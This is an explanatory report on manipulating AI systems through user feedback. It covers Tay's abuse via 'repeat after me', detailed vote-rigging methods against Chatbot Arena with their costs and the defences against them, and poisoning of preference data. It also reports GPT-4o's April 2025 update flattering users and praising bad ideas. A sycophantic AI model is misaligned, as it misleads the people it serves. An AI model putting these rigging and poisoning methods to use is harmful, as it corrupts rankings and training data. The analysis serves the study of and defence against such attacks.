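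Users prompted many of the offensive tweets by writing "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, which Tay then posted. This could happen without any change to the model. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built in this function or Tay learned it from users.

Some of Tay's replies were not repetitions, such as "It was made up" when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened. eWeek also describes a progression from parroting to original replies. But Tay could have picked up such an answer from text it trained on before launch, from earlier messages in the same conversation, or from other users' tweets that day. Only the last would mean that the attack had changed what Tay told other people. Microsoft could have checked by asking the same questions from a new account before and after the attack, but it published no such test. Tay's posts are also not a reliable record of what the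 model had learned. It gave canned answers on some sensitive topics, and several near-identical replies led journalists to suspect that staff were editing its tweets.

Users interacted with Microsoft's chatbot Tay through ordinary conversation, and Microsoft didn't report that Tay learned from ratings or any other reward. If Tay did learn from users' offensive tweets, they poisoned its training text rather than its reward.

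### Votes on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, collects explicit preferences. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores.

To rig the ranking, an attacker has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that, with well-chosen prompts, simple classifiers that counted the words in an answer could tell most target models from the others with more than 95% accuracy. It then uses the site's past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two being compared. The table shows some of the results.

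| Model | Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Rigged votes needed | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

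With 129 models, each appears in about 1.6% of battles (2/129), so an attacker has to start about 65 battles for every useful vote. Models with few votes are generally easier to move. The distance to the next model also matters, and 163 votes were enough to move GPT-4o mini from fourth place to fifth.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to promote a model by also voting in battles between other models. Because the site calculates all the scores together, a vote between two models can affect a third. Suppose the attacker wants to promote model T, which has often beaten model A. A false vote for A against B raises A's score, so T's past wins over A count for more. For each battle, the attacker calculates which vote would most improve T's score relative to the model one place above it.

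In a simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, manipulating any battle, whether or not it included the target model, raised targets by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker manipulated only battles that included the target. A target rose by 5 or 6 places even when it never appeared in the attacker's battles. According to the abstract, "hundreds" of votes can be enough, but these results took 20,000 and assumed that the attacker knew which models were answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to use a classifier to identify the models. Targets rose by about 5 places when the attacker had the full voting record and about 3 with only the public scores.

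Both teams simulated their attacks and cast no rigged votes on the live site. Min and colleagues collected some answers from it, and their classifier correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30. In a note in the other paper, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous Reddit user has claimed to have manipulated it to win bets on which model would rank first, and commenters estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. There seems to be no independent confirmation of the claim.

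Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) lists a bet that pays out according to the leaderboard. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* explains that a trader can profit from a rigged ranking without any connection to the model or its developer. Some contests may be close enough for very few votes to matter. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. This is evidence of a near tie and not of an attack, because an attacker can't delete other people's votes.

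#### Defences against rigged votes

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, the site began adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. If the site rejected previously used prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and classifier for each battle, costing about $2.20. The 45,000 battles needed to put Gemini first would then cost about $99,000. But Min and colleagues found that a single classifier also worked on prompts it had not been trained on, so the real cost could be much lower.

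Checks for unusual voting patterns catch an attacker who votes at random in battles that don't include the target, but an attacker who follows the public ranking in those battles looks normal. The site could show each user slightly altered scores so that anyone who voted to match them would stand out, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.

In tests by Min and colleagues, mixing in about 20% normal votes reduced the detection rate for one of their attacks to 20% and reduced its gain in rank by less than 15%. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the expected winner. Even with the strictest filter, their attacks gained 6 or 7 places.

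#### When votes become training data

Rigged Arena votes change a ranking, but they change a model only if someone trains on them, which is possible because the votes are also preference data. In 2024, for example, the site's operators released about 55,000 conversations with votes for a contest to predict which answer people would prefer, which is the task of a reward model. According to an analysis reported by The Decoder, Google's and OpenAI's models appeared on the site most often, with maximum sampling rates above 34%, which gave those companies more user data. LMArena's operators reject the study's conclusions.

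The 3,127 rigged votes that moved Claude to first place would make up 0.2% of the roughly 1.7 million votes in the simulations, but about 5% of a dataset with 57,477 votes. Attacks on preference data succeeded in some experiments with shares in the range of 5%. However, someone who rigs a ranking votes for a model regardless of the content of its answers. A reward model trained on those votes would probably learn to favour that model's style rather than a particular false claim or a backdoor.

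### GPT-4o and honest ratings

Ratings from ordinary users helped to change GPT-4o in an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, with no known attack involved. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

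This can happen even if every rating is sincere. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, the candid answer scores higher as long as user ratings have a weight below 25%. Above that, training favours flattery. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its signals, so these numbers are only an illustration.

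Unlike Tay's conversations, this channel definitely carried feedback into training. The ratings' contribution is less certain because the update also changed the use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects.

The episode also shows that developers can miss such changes before release. OpenAI's automated evaluations and a small user trial had given good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users noticed the problem within days because it affected so many conversations. If the new behaviour had appeared only in answers about one obscure company, it might have lasted much longer.

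The case is only limited evidence that a deliberate attack would work, because many users liked flattery and pushed the model in the same direction without coordinating. A small group of attackers would have to produce a similar signal by itself, probably on a much narrower subject. Hilel and colleagues' simulated coin-flip attack suggests this may be possible.

### Why there are no confirmed cases

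There appears to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 of coordinated ratings changing a commercial language model. This could be because defences work, attacks are rare or absent, or successful attacks go undisclosed.

Chatbot companies may be filtering out false ratings before training, and the methods Google recommends for spam reports would work at least partly on chatbot ratings. But a good defence should leave a record of failed attacks, like the four attempts on Gmail, and chatbot companies do not seem to have published anything comparable. No one has publicly tested their filters against a determined attacker.

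Attacks may be rare because attackers can expect little return on their effort. A spammer has a direct financial motive and can send test messages to see whether the attack is working. Someone who submits false chatbot ratings doesn't know whether the company will use them, may have to wait months for the next model, and can't easily tell whether the ratings had any effect. Publishing false text on websites that chatbots search, a separate channel, can produce results much sooner. False feedback is common in app stores and email, where it brings quick results, and this also supports the explanation.

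Companies also have little reason to disclose attacks. OpenAI published its account of GPT-4o only after users had noticed the problem. Even Google's relatively open account of spam reports leaves out whether the attacks worked. A company also can't disclose an attack it has not detected or has mistaken for honest error.

The weak incentive is probably the main reason for the lack of cases, because it would also explain why researchers and journalists have not found any attacks that companies kept quiet. It is also the reason most likely to change. If people begin to rely on chatbots to choose products, a company could earn enough from a chatbot's recommendation to make a slow and uncertain attack worthwhile.
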